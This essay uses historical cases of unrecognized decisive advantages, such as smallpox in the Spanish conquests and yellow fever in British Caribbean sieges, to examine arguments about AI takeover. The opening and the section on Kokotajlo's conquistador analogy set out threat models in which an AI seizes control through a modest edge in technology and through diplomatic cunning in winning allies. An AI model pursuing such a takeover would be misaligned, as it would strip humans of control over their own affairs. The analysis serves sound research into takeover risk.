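# Decisive advantages that neither side recognized, and what they imply for AI takeover scenarios

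## What makes an advantage decisive, and what it means not to recognize it

An unrecognized advantage is one that both sides of a contest misjudge. There are several large historical examples. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the Spanish conquest but spared most of the Spaniards. Yellow fever wrecked European armies that besieged Caribbean ports. A deeply indebted Britain outlasted a more populous France in war after war. The people involved had explanations for these events, but they were often wrong or left out the main cause.

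These cases bear on arguments about AI takeover, in which AI systems end up in control of human affairs. Many of those arguments assume an agent that knows how strong it is and intends to use its strength. If large advantages have been decisive in the past even when their holders did not know how strong they were, and sometimes did not intend to use that strength, then those arguments may cover only some of the ways control can change hands.

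### Two senses of "decisive"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* in *Superintelligence* (2014) for superiority, technological or otherwise, large enough to let an actor achieve complete world domination. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* (Pimpale) traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed human intelligence could design still cleverer ones. The size of the advantage needed changes over time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry points out that a technology that would have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) puts the term at the centre of what it calls the dominance doctrine, the view that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will be able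 to neutralize every opponent's defences easily.

Bostrom distinguishes having a decisive advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale considers this definition too broad, because a weapon that its owner would never fire can hardly count as decisive, and adds "plausible political will" as a requirement. Bostrom's definition is more useful for studying what people failed to notice, because it includes actors who hold an advantage and do nothing with it.

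The standard example is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, which follows Bostrom's chapter closely, notes that Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both at times favoured preventive nuclear war against the Soviet Union. The United States instead proposed the Baruch plan of 1946, which would have handed atomic weapons to an international agency, and Stalin rejected it. Everybody knew about the bomb, so the restraint had causes other than a failure to recognize the advantage. Bostrom's list of reasons for holding back, as quoted in a 2020 reader's summary of *Superintelligence*, includes the costs of a takeover, coordination problems, and "confusion and uncertainty". The last of these comes closest to not recognizing an advantage.

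Even a famous advantage can be hard to measure. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on the same chapter, one participant argued that a few atom bombs, quickly replenished, could have given the United States control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, and that losing some cities would not have crippled it.

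Historians use "decisive" in a weaker sense. In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey wrote that decisive wars, which left power very unevenly distributed between the rivals, tended to bring longer periods of peace. A plain *decisive advantage*, in this weaker sense, is one large enough to settle a particular contest, whether a siege or a long run of wars. None of the historical cases comes near Bostrom's threshold, and any argument from them to AI takeover has to account for that difference.

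### Intent, awareness, and never having thought of it

Intent means aiming at the outcome that occurs, and awareness means knowing that one has the means to bring it about. A side can easily have one without the other. The American government of 1946 had awareness without intent. Hernán Cortés, who led the Spanish invasion of Mexico, wanted the conquest but did not know how much smallpox would help him. The London directors of the East India Company often had neither intent nor awareness when their agents took territory in India.

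A lack of awareness can take two forms. A person may know that a factor matters but be unsure how large it is, or may never have thought of it. Economists reserve the word *unawareness* for the second, which Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, describes as "the lack of conception rather than the lack of information". Philosophers have a related term, *limited awareness*, which Steele and Stefánsson use in *Beyond Uncertainty* for deliberation that leaves out something that could change the result in an important way.

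Being uncertain about a danger leaves a commander with more options than being unaware of it. If he fears fever but doesn't know how many men it will kill, he can bring extra troops, attack in a healthier month, or ask somebody who has served there. If he has never considered that mosquitoes might carry the disease, he has no reason to ask about them and no estimate to revise. He can be uncertain about the fever and unaware of the mosquitoes' role at the same time, so we learn little from a statement that he "did not know" about his enemy's advantage.

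### How both sides can miss it

Fever was an advantage whose effect was obvious but whose cause was unknown. Everyone in the Caribbean could see how many people it killed. Lemon juice was another, since naval surgeons could watch sailors recover from scurvy without knowing what in the juice had cured them. People who know only the effect can exploit such an advantage to some extent by rule of thumb, but they cannot tell when the rule will stop working.

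An advantage can also be mistaken for a weakness. Britain's ability to borrow heavily paid for its fleet, but many observers, including British ones, saw the public debt as a sign of coming ruin. This mistake is worse than failing to notice the advantage, because a holder who makes it will try to get rid of the advantage.

Other factors are familiar to everybody, but nearly everybody thinks they are minor. Before 1941, American and Japanese naval planners knew that submarines could sink merchant ships, but they gave far more thought to the battle between the main fleets.

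The East India Company raises a different difficulty, because people on the same side can know different things. Its directors were months away by sea from the officers who commanded its troops, and could not know what those officers were able to do until they had done it. An officer might understand his strength quite well while the people legally responsible for him did not. Anyone who claims that a side was unaware of its advantage therefore has to specify who on that side was unaware.

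These errors may hide an advantage's cause, direction, size, or existence. Pimpale divides the routes to dominance into public capabilities, which an owner can reveal and use as a threat, and covert ones, which work only while they stay secret. Whichever error is involved, an advantage that nobody recognizes fits neither category. It deters no one, and no one is saving it for the right moment, so it becomes apparent only if the contest takes place.

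### Why it matters who knows

Whether the contest takes place depends partly on how strong each side thinks it is. Blainey held that war is "a dispute about measurements" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, 1973). He argued that fighting starts when nations disagree about which of them is stronger and stops when they agree again. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon recast this as a bargaining problem and corrected it. Because both sides lose something by fighting, there should always be some peaceful division that both prefer to war, and he asks what stops them from finding it.

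In his illustration, two parties are splitting $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

A small change to his numbers shows the effect of a hidden advantage. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and war costs each side 10. A would actually win nine times in ten, but both sides believe the odds are even, so each values war at 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40. A will accept any share of 40 or more, and B will concede any share up to 60, so any split that gives A between 40 and 60 avoids war. A is strong enough to insist on 80, but neither side knows this and the bargaining won't reveal it.

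If only A discovers that it has a 90% chance of winning, war is worth 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 to A, so A will accept nothing less. B still believes the odds are even and will concede at most 60, so no division satisfies both.

| Who knows the true odds | A's estimate of its own chance | B's estimate of its own chance | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 60 | Peace, with 40 to 60 for A |
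| A alone | 0.9 | 0.5 | 80 | 60 | No acceptable split |
| B alone | 0.5 | 0.1 | 40 | 100 | Peace, with 40 to 100 for A |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.1 | 80 | 100 | Peace, with 80 to 100 for A |
| Neither, and both overrate themselves (true odds even) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 80 | 20 | No acceptable split |

The danger arises when only the stronger side, A, discovers its advantage. If the weaker side, B, finds out first, it has strong reason to keep quiet and settle. If both find out together, A gets a much larger share, but they still don't fight. With the losses from fighting assumed here, peace is possible as long as the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 1.2. If B's estimate stays at 0.5, A's can rise from 0.5 to 0.7 before any further increase rules out a deal.

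Fearon argues that A can't simply tell B about its advantage because B would have no reason to believe it, since a weak A would gain by making the same claim. Proving the claim may also weaken A's position, because showing an enemy how you plan to beat him helps him prepare. His example is the Russo-Japanese War. Just before it began in 1904, Russian leaders thought victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty, provided that it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence on Russian forces in the region, and knew more than any European power, except perhaps its ally Britain, about how good its own untested army was. It could not share any of this without losing the benefit, so Russia kept refusing concessions to an opponent it considered weak.

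The last row of the table shows *mutual optimism*, the case that made Blainey's book well known. The Sydney Institute's *The Paradoxes of War* quotes his observation that most nations went to war with "an unjustified degree of optimism", each side's leaders expecting to win. An unrecognized advantage is nearly the reverse. The optimists' estimates add up to 1.8, so anyone who saw both would know that somebody had made a mistake. In the first row the estimates add up to exactly 1, so they are consistent even though both are wrong. Fearon's rational states could in principle resolve a disagreement by pooling what they know, but A and B could share everything and remain just as mistaken, because neither has information that would correct the other.

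The model has limits, and Fearon points out some of them. He argues, against Blainey, that states can go to war without disagreeing about their strength, because a state can also misjudge how much its opponent minds the costs of fighting. Two states that agree about a *coming* shift in power may also fight, because the declining one may attack early to avoid having to accept a worse peace later. So shared knowledge is safe in the table only because A already has its advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything. The argument that states must race to build it assumes they know it would bring a decisive military advantage, since a state that didn't know this would have no motive to race. But a rival that also knows this has a motive to attack the project before it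 is finished.

Most of the historical contests did involve fighting, but it broke out for reasons unconnected with the hidden advantage. Blainey called war "the most reliable and most objective test" of which side is stronger (quoted in the blog Isegoria's 2014 post *War*). But when nobody understands the advantage, war shows only who won, and the winners can credit their courage or their God.

### Three questions and two hazards

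Three questions apply to every historical case. The first is what each side believed beforehand, which separates an unrecognized advantage from a secret one. The second is whether the outcome would have differed without the advantage. This tests whether the advantage was decisive, since a large factor that nobody notices can still make no difference to who wins. The third is who noticed the advantage first and how long that took, which shows how long an advantage can operate before anyone can use it on purpose or guard against it.

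Hindsight can distort the answers to all of these questions. A modern reader who knows that mosquitoes carry disease will take an eighteenth-century complaint about the air near swamps for a near-discovery, even if the writer was nowhere near it. What people wrote, ordered and paid for before the result was known is better evidence than anything they said afterwards. Hindsight also makes foresight look more reliable than it was. Pimpale cites H. G. Wells, who described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, as a sign that people can spot dangerous technologies in advance. Wells was right, but we remember his prediction because the bomb worked, so his success is weak evidence of how often such forecasts come true.

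The other hazard is choosing cases because they ended dramatically. A participant in Katja Grace's group cited the Spanish conquests as proof of what a small force with better technology can do, and added that it was no fluke because it had happened twice, under Cortés and then under Francisco Pizarro in Peru. Others objected that disease and many local allies accounted for much of the Spanish success. A simpler objection is that two successes mean little until somebody counts the expeditions that failed.

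The bargaining example suggests a deeper problem. Blainey based his theory on the international wars fought since 1700, so it rests on cases where bargaining had already failed. A hidden advantage of the kind in the table's first row leads to an ordinary settlement, which historians have no reason to investigate. Nor can anyone list the advantages that are still unrecognized today. The known cases can show that such advantages exist and how they went unnoticed, but not how common they are.

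## Smallpox and the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru

Smallpox was already killing people in the Caribbean when Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast of Mexico in April 1519. It had broken out on Hispaniola the previous December. Indigenous Mexico's *Smallpox Comes to the Americas (1507-1524)* puts the deaths there at a third of the remaining native population by May 1519, and at half in Cuba and Puerto Rico. The disease reached Mexico a year after Cortés landed, on ships that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him.

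### From the landing to the fall of Tenochtitlan

Cortés had about 500 men and permission to explore and to bring back captives to work in Cuba. He decided instead to conquer the empire of the Mexica, whom most people now call the Aztecs. He allied with Tlaxcala, an independent state and longtime enemy of the Mexica, and reached the Mexica's island capital, Tenochtitlan, in November. He took the ruler, Moctezuma, hostage there and governed through him for some months.

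In April 1520 Pánfilo de Narváez landed near Veracruz with about twice as many men as Cortés had. Cortés marched to the coast, defeated him and added the survivors to his own force. Somebody in Narváez's party had smallpox. Most Spanish chroniclers blamed an enslaved African, but Robert McCaa's *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (1995) points to an earlier witness, the judge Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, who sailed with the fleet and blamed Indians from Cuba travelling with it.

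Smallpox did not reach Tenochtitlan until September or October, after the Mexica had driven the Spaniards out. While Cortés was at the coast, his men in the capital had massacred Mexica nobles at a festival and provoked a revolt. Cortés returned, but on the night of June 30 he had to fight his way out with terrible losses. He took refuge in Tlaxcala, which was already his most important ally.

The epidemic in the capital lasted about sixty days. Cuitláhuac, Moctezuma's brother, had driven the Spaniards out and then become ruler. He died of smallpox in late November or early December, after eighty days in power. His small son and several lords of Chalco, at the southern end of the valley, also died.

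Smallpox also killed leaders on Cortés's side. After the retreat, when the Mexica were trying to unite everyone against the invaders, Maxixcatzin of Tlaxcala, the first highland ruler to support Cortés, persuaded the Tlaxcalans to stay loyal. He died soon afterwards, once the alliance was secure. If smallpox had killed him a few weeks earlier, Cortés might have lost his refuge.

Cortés returned to the valley around the end of the year. The new Mexica ruler, Cuauhtémoc, was young and hadn't had time to establish himself. Cortés won over or defeated the subject towns one at a time and put a small fleet on the lake. He began the final assault in May 1521 and took the city in August.

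### How many people died

Nobody counted the dead, so death tolls for the smallpox epidemic are estimates. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) puts the toll at 5 to 8 million. Estimates of Mexico's whole population in 1519 range from 4.5 million to 30 million. That toll would exceed the lowest population estimate and amount to between a sixth and a little over a quarter of the highest.

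The historian Francis Brooks went to the other extreme, arguing that the epidemic was "a mild attack of smallpox" of the kind Europe was used to. He claimed that later writers had copied the story of mass death from a Franciscan friar, Toribio de Motolinía, who had shaped it to match the plagues of Egypt. McCaa had some sympathy for this view at first but dropped it after checking the sources in Spanish and in Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica and many of their neighbours. Vázquez de Ayllón, for example, wrote his report in August 1520, nearly four years before Motolinía arrived in Mexico. McCaa also found that historians had been quoting a corrupt abridgement of the friar's work. Motolinía wrote that half the people died in some provinces, and an editor changed this to more than half in most provinces. McCaa himself estimates that between a tenth and a half of the people died, perhaps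 near the midpoint of that range.

Archaeology has not narrowed the range. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Archaeologists Analyze How Diseases Impacted Indigenous Populations in the Americas* (2026), researchers who reviewed evidence from several regions of the Americas found no documented colonial-era mass burial that has been attributed to smallpox. There may have been too few healthy people left to bury the dead, or archaeologists may not have found the graves yet.

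The much larger losses often quoted, of 90% or more, cover the whole century. Epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576 killed another 7 to 17 million people, and Acuna-Soto and colleagues think the cause was a native haemorrhagic fever carried by rodents. Those deaths came long after Tenochtitlan fell, so they can't help explain why it fell.

Smallpox was worse in Mexico than in Spain partly because it struck adults and children together, leaving whole households ill with nobody to bring them water or food. Nearly every Spaniard caught it as a child, and those who survived were immune for life. McCaa illustrates the importance of nursing with an outbreak among the Hopi in 1898–99. Of 421 infected people who accepted nursing, 24 (6%) died, while the death rate in a smaller settlement that refused it was 74%. The groups chose for themselves, so the comparison isn't clean, but the gap is very large.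 McCaa finds no proof of the common idea that Europeans had inherited a resistance to smallpox. Whatever its source, the Spaniards' advantage was a case of differential immunity, a difference between two populations in how easily a disease infects or kills them. In the Caribbean, differential immunity later worked against European armies.

### What each side thought the disease was

The Spaniards knew that smallpox passed from one person to another. They called this *pegar*, "to stick", and a Spanish medical manual written before 1431 contains advice that healthy people keep away from the sick. But they knew smallpox as an illness of children and could not explain why it was killing grown men in Mexico.

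Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone spread smallpox on purpose. Vázquez de Ayllón complained to the emperor about the expedition that had carried it to the mainland, and reported that the disease had done great harm. The Spaniards wanted Indians alive to work and pay tribute, and deaths on the islands had already left them short of labour. When measles arrived in 1531, people in Mexico were warned in time not to bathe while ill, and Motolinía thought this was one reason fewer of them died than had died of smallpox.

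Cortés gave smallpox half a page in about 250 pages of letters from 1520 to 1526. He left it out of his October 1520 letter to the emperor. In May 1522 he mentioned it to explain why he had been appointing native rulers. So many chiefs had died, he wrote, that their people were asking him to choose the next ones. The brevity of his account is weak evidence of what he believed, because he was writing to win a reward and had good reason to credit his own skill. His 1522 explanation does show that he understood one political use of the epidemic once it had happened.

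Some of his men noticed more. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, a foot soldier, recalled in a later history, excerpted in Virginia Tech's *Smallpox in Mexico*, that the Spanish entered Texcoco unopposed in January 1521 partly because its warriors were still weak from smallpox. Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia testified in the early 1540s that the disease had killed more than a quarter of the native people and shortened the war. He was probably about right on both counts, but he attributed the deaths to God: "miraculously Our Lord killed them and removed them from before us".

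Not every Spaniard thought that God was helping the army. Virginia Tech's *The Ten Plagues* describes Motolinía as an outspoken critic of the Spanish laity. He compared Mexico's sufferings with the plagues of Egypt but blamed most of them on human cruelty.

The Nahua, the Nahuatl-speaking peoples of central Mexico, had never seen the disease and named it after its symptoms, calling it blisters or "the great rash". Their fullest account is in the Florentine Codex. Virginia Tech's *Aztec Account of the First Smallpox Epidemic* explains that the friar Bernardino de Sahagún compiled the codex from the testimony of elders who had lived through the conquest. The elders remembered people who could not turn over in bed without crying out, and others who starved because no one could look after them. They also remembered that the epidemic had greatly weakened the Mexica warriors. Their description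 gives the disease's dates, symptoms and effects, but no cause. In Tecamachalco, further south-east, the local annalists recorded a frightful smallpox as the event of 1520 and didn't mention the conquest.

Both sides could see within months that smallpox was changing the war. Neither knew that the Spaniards were immune because they had had the disease as children, and neither could have planned for that in advance. The Spaniards had some warning from the Caribbean islands, but there is no evidence that Cortés used it in planning his campaign. Historians took centuries to treat the disease as central to the conquests. Alfred Crosby's first work on the subject, published in 1967, did much to bring about that change.

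### Peru and the death of Huayna Capac

In the usual account, smallpox reached Peru before the Spaniards. It spread south from Panama and in the mid-1520s killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and then his heir, Ninan Cuyochi. Two other sons, Atahualpa and Huáscar, fought a civil war over the succession. Atahualpa had just won it when Francisco Pizarro reached him in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Pizarro captured Atahualpa in an ambush, allied with the factions that opposed him, and had him killed in 1533.

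The civil war certainly happened, but the smallpox is much less certain. *Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2013) calls the documentary evidence for a smallpox epidemic in the region before 1558 "both thin and contradictory". The Incas had no writing, and Spanish chroniclers who asked years later about the emperor's death heard of fevers, smallpox and measles. Quechua, the Incas' language, had one term for both smallpox and measles.

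Kiracofe and Marr (2002), in *The Great Andean Epidemic of 1524-5*, trace how historians came to treat a tentative diagnosis of smallpox as settled. In 1913 José Toribio Polo called smallpox and measles the probable cause. In 1951 Juan Lastres was "inclined" towards smallpox but thought it might have been typhus. Henry Dobyns dropped these doubts in 1963, and by 1981 Noble David Cook was writing of "general agreement on diagnosis", although nobody had found any new evidence.

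Kiracofe and Marr suspect bartonellosis, a bacterial disease native to the Andes. Sand flies carry it, and it causes fever and skin eruptions. Their best argument is that the Spaniards also mistook the disease for smallpox when they caught it themselves. In 1531 an illness on the coast of Ecuador killed as many as 60 of Pizarro's men. One witness described warts full of blood, which fits bartonellosis, but another Spanish writer called the disease a kind of smallpox.

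In July 2026 geneticists announced the first ancient smallpox genomes from the Americas, recovered from the remains of two people in northern Chile. *Ancient genomes reveal how European colonisation brought smallpox to the Americas* (2026), a statement from Trinity College Dublin, one of the geneticists' universities, presents this as the first molecular confirmation that colonization brought the virus. But the two people lived between 1492 and 1631, according to Scientific American's *Chilean mummies reveal a lost lineage of smallpox*, a range far too wide to show whether smallpox was in the Andes in the 1520s. CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA*, a report on the same discovery, still describes the evidence about Huayna Capac's death as inconclusive.

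The diagnosis affects what kind of advantage Pizarro had. If a local fever killed the emperor and his heir, Pizarro was lucky in his timing, but if smallpox killed them, earlier Spanish voyages had broken the Inca succession before any Spaniard knew who was in line for it. Either way, Pizarro did not cause the deaths. Some Andean explanations of the emperor's death were supernatural. PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas* retells one from 1613, in which a messenger in dark clothes brings a box of things like paper butterflies, and their escape foretells the disaster.

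### Kokotajlo's argument and the objection from disease

These conquests entered the debate about AI takeover largely through Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). Kokotajlo was replying to people who thought an AI could seize control only if it had godlike technology or more power than the rest of the world combined. His third case, Afonso de Albuquerque, captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and against enemies who also had cannon.

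Kokotajlo argued that all three men had better technology than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly better. He doubted that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it, and left, even though they would have known the country far better than the Spaniards did. He thought they would have lacked the Spaniards' experience. The Spaniards had conquered strangers before, and Pizarro had Cortés's example to follow, while the rulers they met had never dealt with anything like them. That experience made the Spaniards better at strategy and diplomacy. Kokotajlo reasoned that if a modest lead in technology and cunning was enough for them, it might be enough for an AI.

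Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that disease was the main reason the Spanish won. Barnett pointed out that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had technology no better than the Aztecs' or the Incas'. Africans, unlike Native Americans, were immune to Old World diseases. Afonso, who had no help from disease, captured ports but did not conquer empires. Barnett concluded that if the conquests hold a lesson about AI, it is to worry about engineered pandemics.

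Kokotajlo argued that disease leaves most of the surprise unexplained. If a small force appears to have beaten an empire 10,000 times its size, but disease had already destroyed nine-tenths of the empire's strength, then the force still beat an empire 1,000 times its size, which is nearly as surprising. The dispute depended on whether a state's strength falls in proportion to its population. Barnett thought that a state that loses 90% of its people also loses its chain of command and can hardly act as a state. Kokotajlo replied that the early epidemics had killed closer to half, and that he knew of no case in which the Black Death, which was about as deadly, had let a small band of outsiders take over a European kingdom. That comparison is weaker than it seems, because the plague also killed Europe's neighbours, whereas the Spaniards in Mexico in 1520 were largely immune to smallpox.

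At first he partly conceded, adding a caveat to his conclusion: "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." Later he withdrew the caveat, writing that he had read "three giant history books" and that his original claims were correct.

He published a list of predictions, each with a probability, before reading William Prescott's nineteenth-century history of the two conquests, and scored them after finishing it.

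| Prediction | Probability he gave | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Disease killed similar numbers of Cortés's allies and enemies, to within a factor of ten | 80% | Yes |
| Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without disease | 80% | Yes, and possibly more than 50% |
| The book would show disease helping the Spaniards to keep control later | 60% | Probably not |
| The Mexica understood Spanish weapons and tactics less well than the Spaniards understood theirs | 80% | Yes |
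| The Mexica were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65% | Unclear |
| Armour mattered most, then horses, steel weapons and guns | 20% | No, horses came first |
| In Peru, disease mattered mainly by reducing numbers and starting the civil war | 70% | Yes |
| Pizarro learned his strategy from Cortés | 90% | Yes |
| The Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs | 50% | Yes |

He deserves credit for writing these down first and reporting the ones that failed. But he worded them loosely, graded them himself, and relied mainly on a book from the 1840s. Historians' views have changed since then, as the title of *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* suggests. That review essay praises recent books that avoid popular explanations based on technology or disease.

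The bigger problem is that the prediction in the second row is easy to meet. Suppose that smallpox raised Cortés's chance of winning from 40% to 80%, and that it could only help him. Then in half of the cases where he won with smallpox, he would have lost without it. If his chance without it was 20%, the share rises to three-quarters. Both 40% and 20% are well above the 10% in the prediction, so Kokotajlo could be right about that and smallpox could still have decided the war. His verdict undermines the claim that disease did everything, but it leaves open whether Cortés would have won without it.

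### Native allies and the question of what was decisive

By Kokotajlo's figures, about 1,000 Spaniards fought beside 80,000 to 200,000 native allies in the final assault on Tenochtitlan, making up roughly 1% of the army or less. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall includes among the myths the idea that Cortés and 500 men brought down the empire. That idea leaves out the tens of thousands of Mesoamericans who served as warriors, guides and translators, according to an Oxford University Press article (2021). Restall describes the conquest as in many respects a civil war between native peoples, according to Publishers Weekly.

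Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, also rejects the old explanation that the Spaniards won because the Mexicans took them for gods. She traces the story to Francisco López de Gómara, Cortés's chaplain, who published it in 1552 and had never been to the Americas. Without religious awe as an explanation, people's reasons for joining Cortés look political. The Tlaxcalans wanted to destroy an old enemy. They succeeded, but the war also led to a Spanish empire that few of them can have intended.

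Kokotajlo came to stress allies too. In his June 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described takeover as a "diplomatic process" of persuading people to obey, in which each victory brings new allies for the next fight. Asked about conquistadors who had failed, he guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered the Americas, found little and starved, and said that Cortés and Pizarro had each come close to the same end. He also thought the Americas had no other empires as large as those in Mexico and Peru for conquistadors to fail against.

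Smallpox helped Cortés largely by making allies easier to win, so historians don't have to choose between disease and allies as explanations for his victory. Nearly everybody on both sides was Mesoamerican, and the disease probably killed about equal numbers on each. But the two alliances depended on different people. A new Mexica ruler normally had to lead campaigns against the subject towns to secure their obedience. Moctezuma and Cuitláhuac died within months of each other, and Cortés was back in the valley before Cuauhtémoc had a chance to do this. The Spanish command survived intact, and towns that had lost their lords were asking Cortés to name new ones.

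Whether Cortés would have won without smallpox depends on what counts as winning. His position was desperate in the summer of 1520, after the Mexica, under their new ruler Cuitláhuac, had driven him out of Tenochtitlan and killed a large part of his army. Without smallpox, Cuitláhuac would probably have had at least another year to rally his subjects and prepare for a siege. But Cortés still had Tlaxcala as an ally, reinforcements were arriving from the coast, and the empire's subjects had resented it long before the epidemic. Smallpox may well have decided the campaign of 1521, but nobody can show that it did. It is less likely to have decided whether Spain would ever rule Mexico, because other expeditions would have followed and one of them would eventually have brought the disease.

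Cortés intended to conquer Mexico, and he understood what his horses, steel and alliances could do. But his men had also caught smallpox as children, and he did not know this was an advantage until the disease was killing his enemies. Even then, neither he nor anyone with him could explain why his men were protected.

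## Yellow fever and malaria in the wars for the Caribbean

Yellow fever helped Spain keep its empire, as smallpox had helped it conquer Mexico. Britain, which had the stronger navy by the eighteenth century, repeatedly tried to take Spanish ports in the Caribbean. Most of these expeditions failed, and Britain soon gave back Havana, the greatest port it captured. *Ecology, Epidemics and Empires*, by the historian J. R. McNeill (1999), traced this pattern to differential immunity. Yellow fever killed soldiers fresh from Europe and mostly spared people who had grown up in the region. McNeill expanded the argument in *Mosquito Empires* (2010).

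### How sugar plantations bred the mosquito

Yellow fever is caused by a virus of African origin. In towns and on plantations, one species of mosquito, *Aedes aegypti*, carries the virus from person to person. This mosquito seldom travels more than 300 metres from where it hatched, and it lays its eggs in water stored in jars, barrels and cisterns. Before 1640 the Caribbean lowlands had few such containers and few people to bite.

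Sugar planting brought the Caribbean more mosquitoes and more people for them to infect. Planters partly refined their sugar by leaving it half-crystallized in clay pots for months while the molasses drained out. A small plantation needed hundreds of these pots and a big one tens of thousands. For most of the year they stood empty and collected rain, in which mosquitoes could breed. Planters also cleared forests to grow cane, which left fewer birds to eat the mosquitoes. Slave ships brought more people from West Africa, and probably more mosquitoes. The Caribbean's population rose from about 200,000 in 1640 to over 2 million in 1800.

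The first clear epidemic of yellow fever began in Barbados in 1647 and killed perhaps 20–30% of the population in the places it reached. The disease then disappeared for almost forty years, probably because too few people were left who could catch it. Those who survive it are immune for life. An infected person can pass the virus to a mosquito for only three to six days, and the mosquito lives only a few weeks, so transmission stops when most people nearby are immune. Children usually have a mild case that often goes unnoticed. Anyone who grew up where the virus was always present, whether in West Africa or later in a Caribbean port, was therefore likely to be immune as an adult.

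From the 1680s, England and France sent thousands of young men to the Caribbean who had never been exposed to yellow fever. Rear-Admiral Sir Francis Wheler, who sailed in 1693 to attack the French islands and Canada, said that sickness had killed 1,300 of his 2,100 sailors and 1,800 of his 2,400 soldiers. Sending extra men to make up for expected losses could make an epidemic worse, because it gave the virus more people to infect. But a local garrison could take in a few newcomers at little risk, because most of its men were immune.

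### Why a fortress had only to hold out for some weeks

European engineers designed fortresses to withstand a siege for six to eight weeks, by which time a friendly army was supposed to arrive. This made less sense in the Americas, since help from Europe took months. France built such a fortress at Louisbourg, in what is now Nova Scotia, and lost it twice, each time after a siege of seven weeks. But in the Caribbean, according to McNeill in *Yellow Fever Rampant and British Ambition Repulsed, 1690–1780*, a chapter of the 2010 book, defenders could expect yellow fever to ruin the besiegers before the walls gave way. In 1999 he thought that the defenders generally had to hold out for three to six weeks, while the book's opening chapter, *The Argument (and Its Limits) in Brief*, gives two months.

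The delay comes from how the virus spreads. Chapman (2023), in *Force Projection in the Time of Scurvy*, explains that a person falls ill three to six days after being bitten, and a mosquito that bites the patient needs at least twelve more days before it can infect anyone else. Suppose ten soldiers catch the virus on the day they land, and each case leads to ten more. Ten men fall ill in the first week, a hundred in the third or fourth, a thousand in the fifth or sixth, and ten thousand between the seventh and the ninth. Real epidemics are less regular, but an army could easily look fit to fight for a month and be helpless a month later.

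### Cartagena, 1741

Britain went to war with Spain in 1739 and sent its largest expedition against Cartagena, on the coast of present-day Colombia. Admiral Edward Vernon commanded the fleet and Brigadier General Thomas Wentworth the army. The troops landed in March 1741 and spent two weeks capturing the castle at the entrance to the outer bay. Vernon kept pestering Wentworth to hurry, warning that the climate would soon strike down his men.

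A second castle, San Felipe, guarded the city on its landward side. Wentworth meant to batter down its walls but feared that the rains would come before his guns were ready, so he tried to storm it before dawn on April 9. His guides got lost, the Spanish were waiting, and he lost 683 men killed and wounded. Vernon refused to lend him sailors as reinforcements, so the army gave up, and the expedition left for Jamaica at the end of the month. In May alone disease killed 1,617 soldiers, more than a fifth of the army.

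McNeill's figures for the losses look inconsistent because they cover different periods. The 1999 article gives the deaths at Cartagena as 41% of all the men under Vernon's command and 70% of the soldiers who went ashore. The 2010 book says that 22,000 of 29,000 men died within a few months of arriving to besiege the city, but McNeill (2016), in *The Mosquito-Borne Ailments That Changed the World Before Zika*, makes clear that this toll includes the failed attack on Santiago de Cuba that followed. The 1999 article's figure for the whole expedition, about three-quarters of the men, agrees with the book's 76%. The two still differ on the size of the force, which is "nearly 25,000" in the article and 29,000 in the book.

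| Source | Period covered | Size of force | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNeill, 1999 | Cartagena only | Nearly 25,000 | 41%, or roughly 10,000 |
| McNeill, 1999 | Whole expedition, 1740–42 | Nearly 25,000 | About three-quarters, or roughly 18,500 |
| McNeill, 2010 | Whole expedition | 29,000 | 22,000 |
| Chapman, 2023 | Whole expedition | About 10,000 soldiers planned, plus the fleet | 13,000–15,000 |

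Chapman's lower total deserves some weight because he worked from the army's muster rolls, but some of the rolls are missing, and the navy's losses come from other records.

Chapman also disputes that yellow fever saved the city. McNeill thinks Britain would "almost surely" have won without it. Chapman notes that the epidemic was only beginning when Wentworth ordered the assault, and argues that better commanders would have kept up the siege and taken Cartagena. An earlier historian, Julián de Zulueta, had likewise credited Spanish tenacity and British blundering. McNeill replied that the British attacked without proper preparation because Vernon dreaded the growing epidemic. Chapman agrees that fear of disease drove the decision, so they disagree about whether the fear was justified.

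Chapman's own dates suggest that it partly was. The British had needed ten days to build a battery at the first castle and four more to breach the wall. At that rate, San Felipe would have fallen in late April, before the worst of the epidemic. But the British would still have had to capture the city, possibly in the month when a fifth of the army died.

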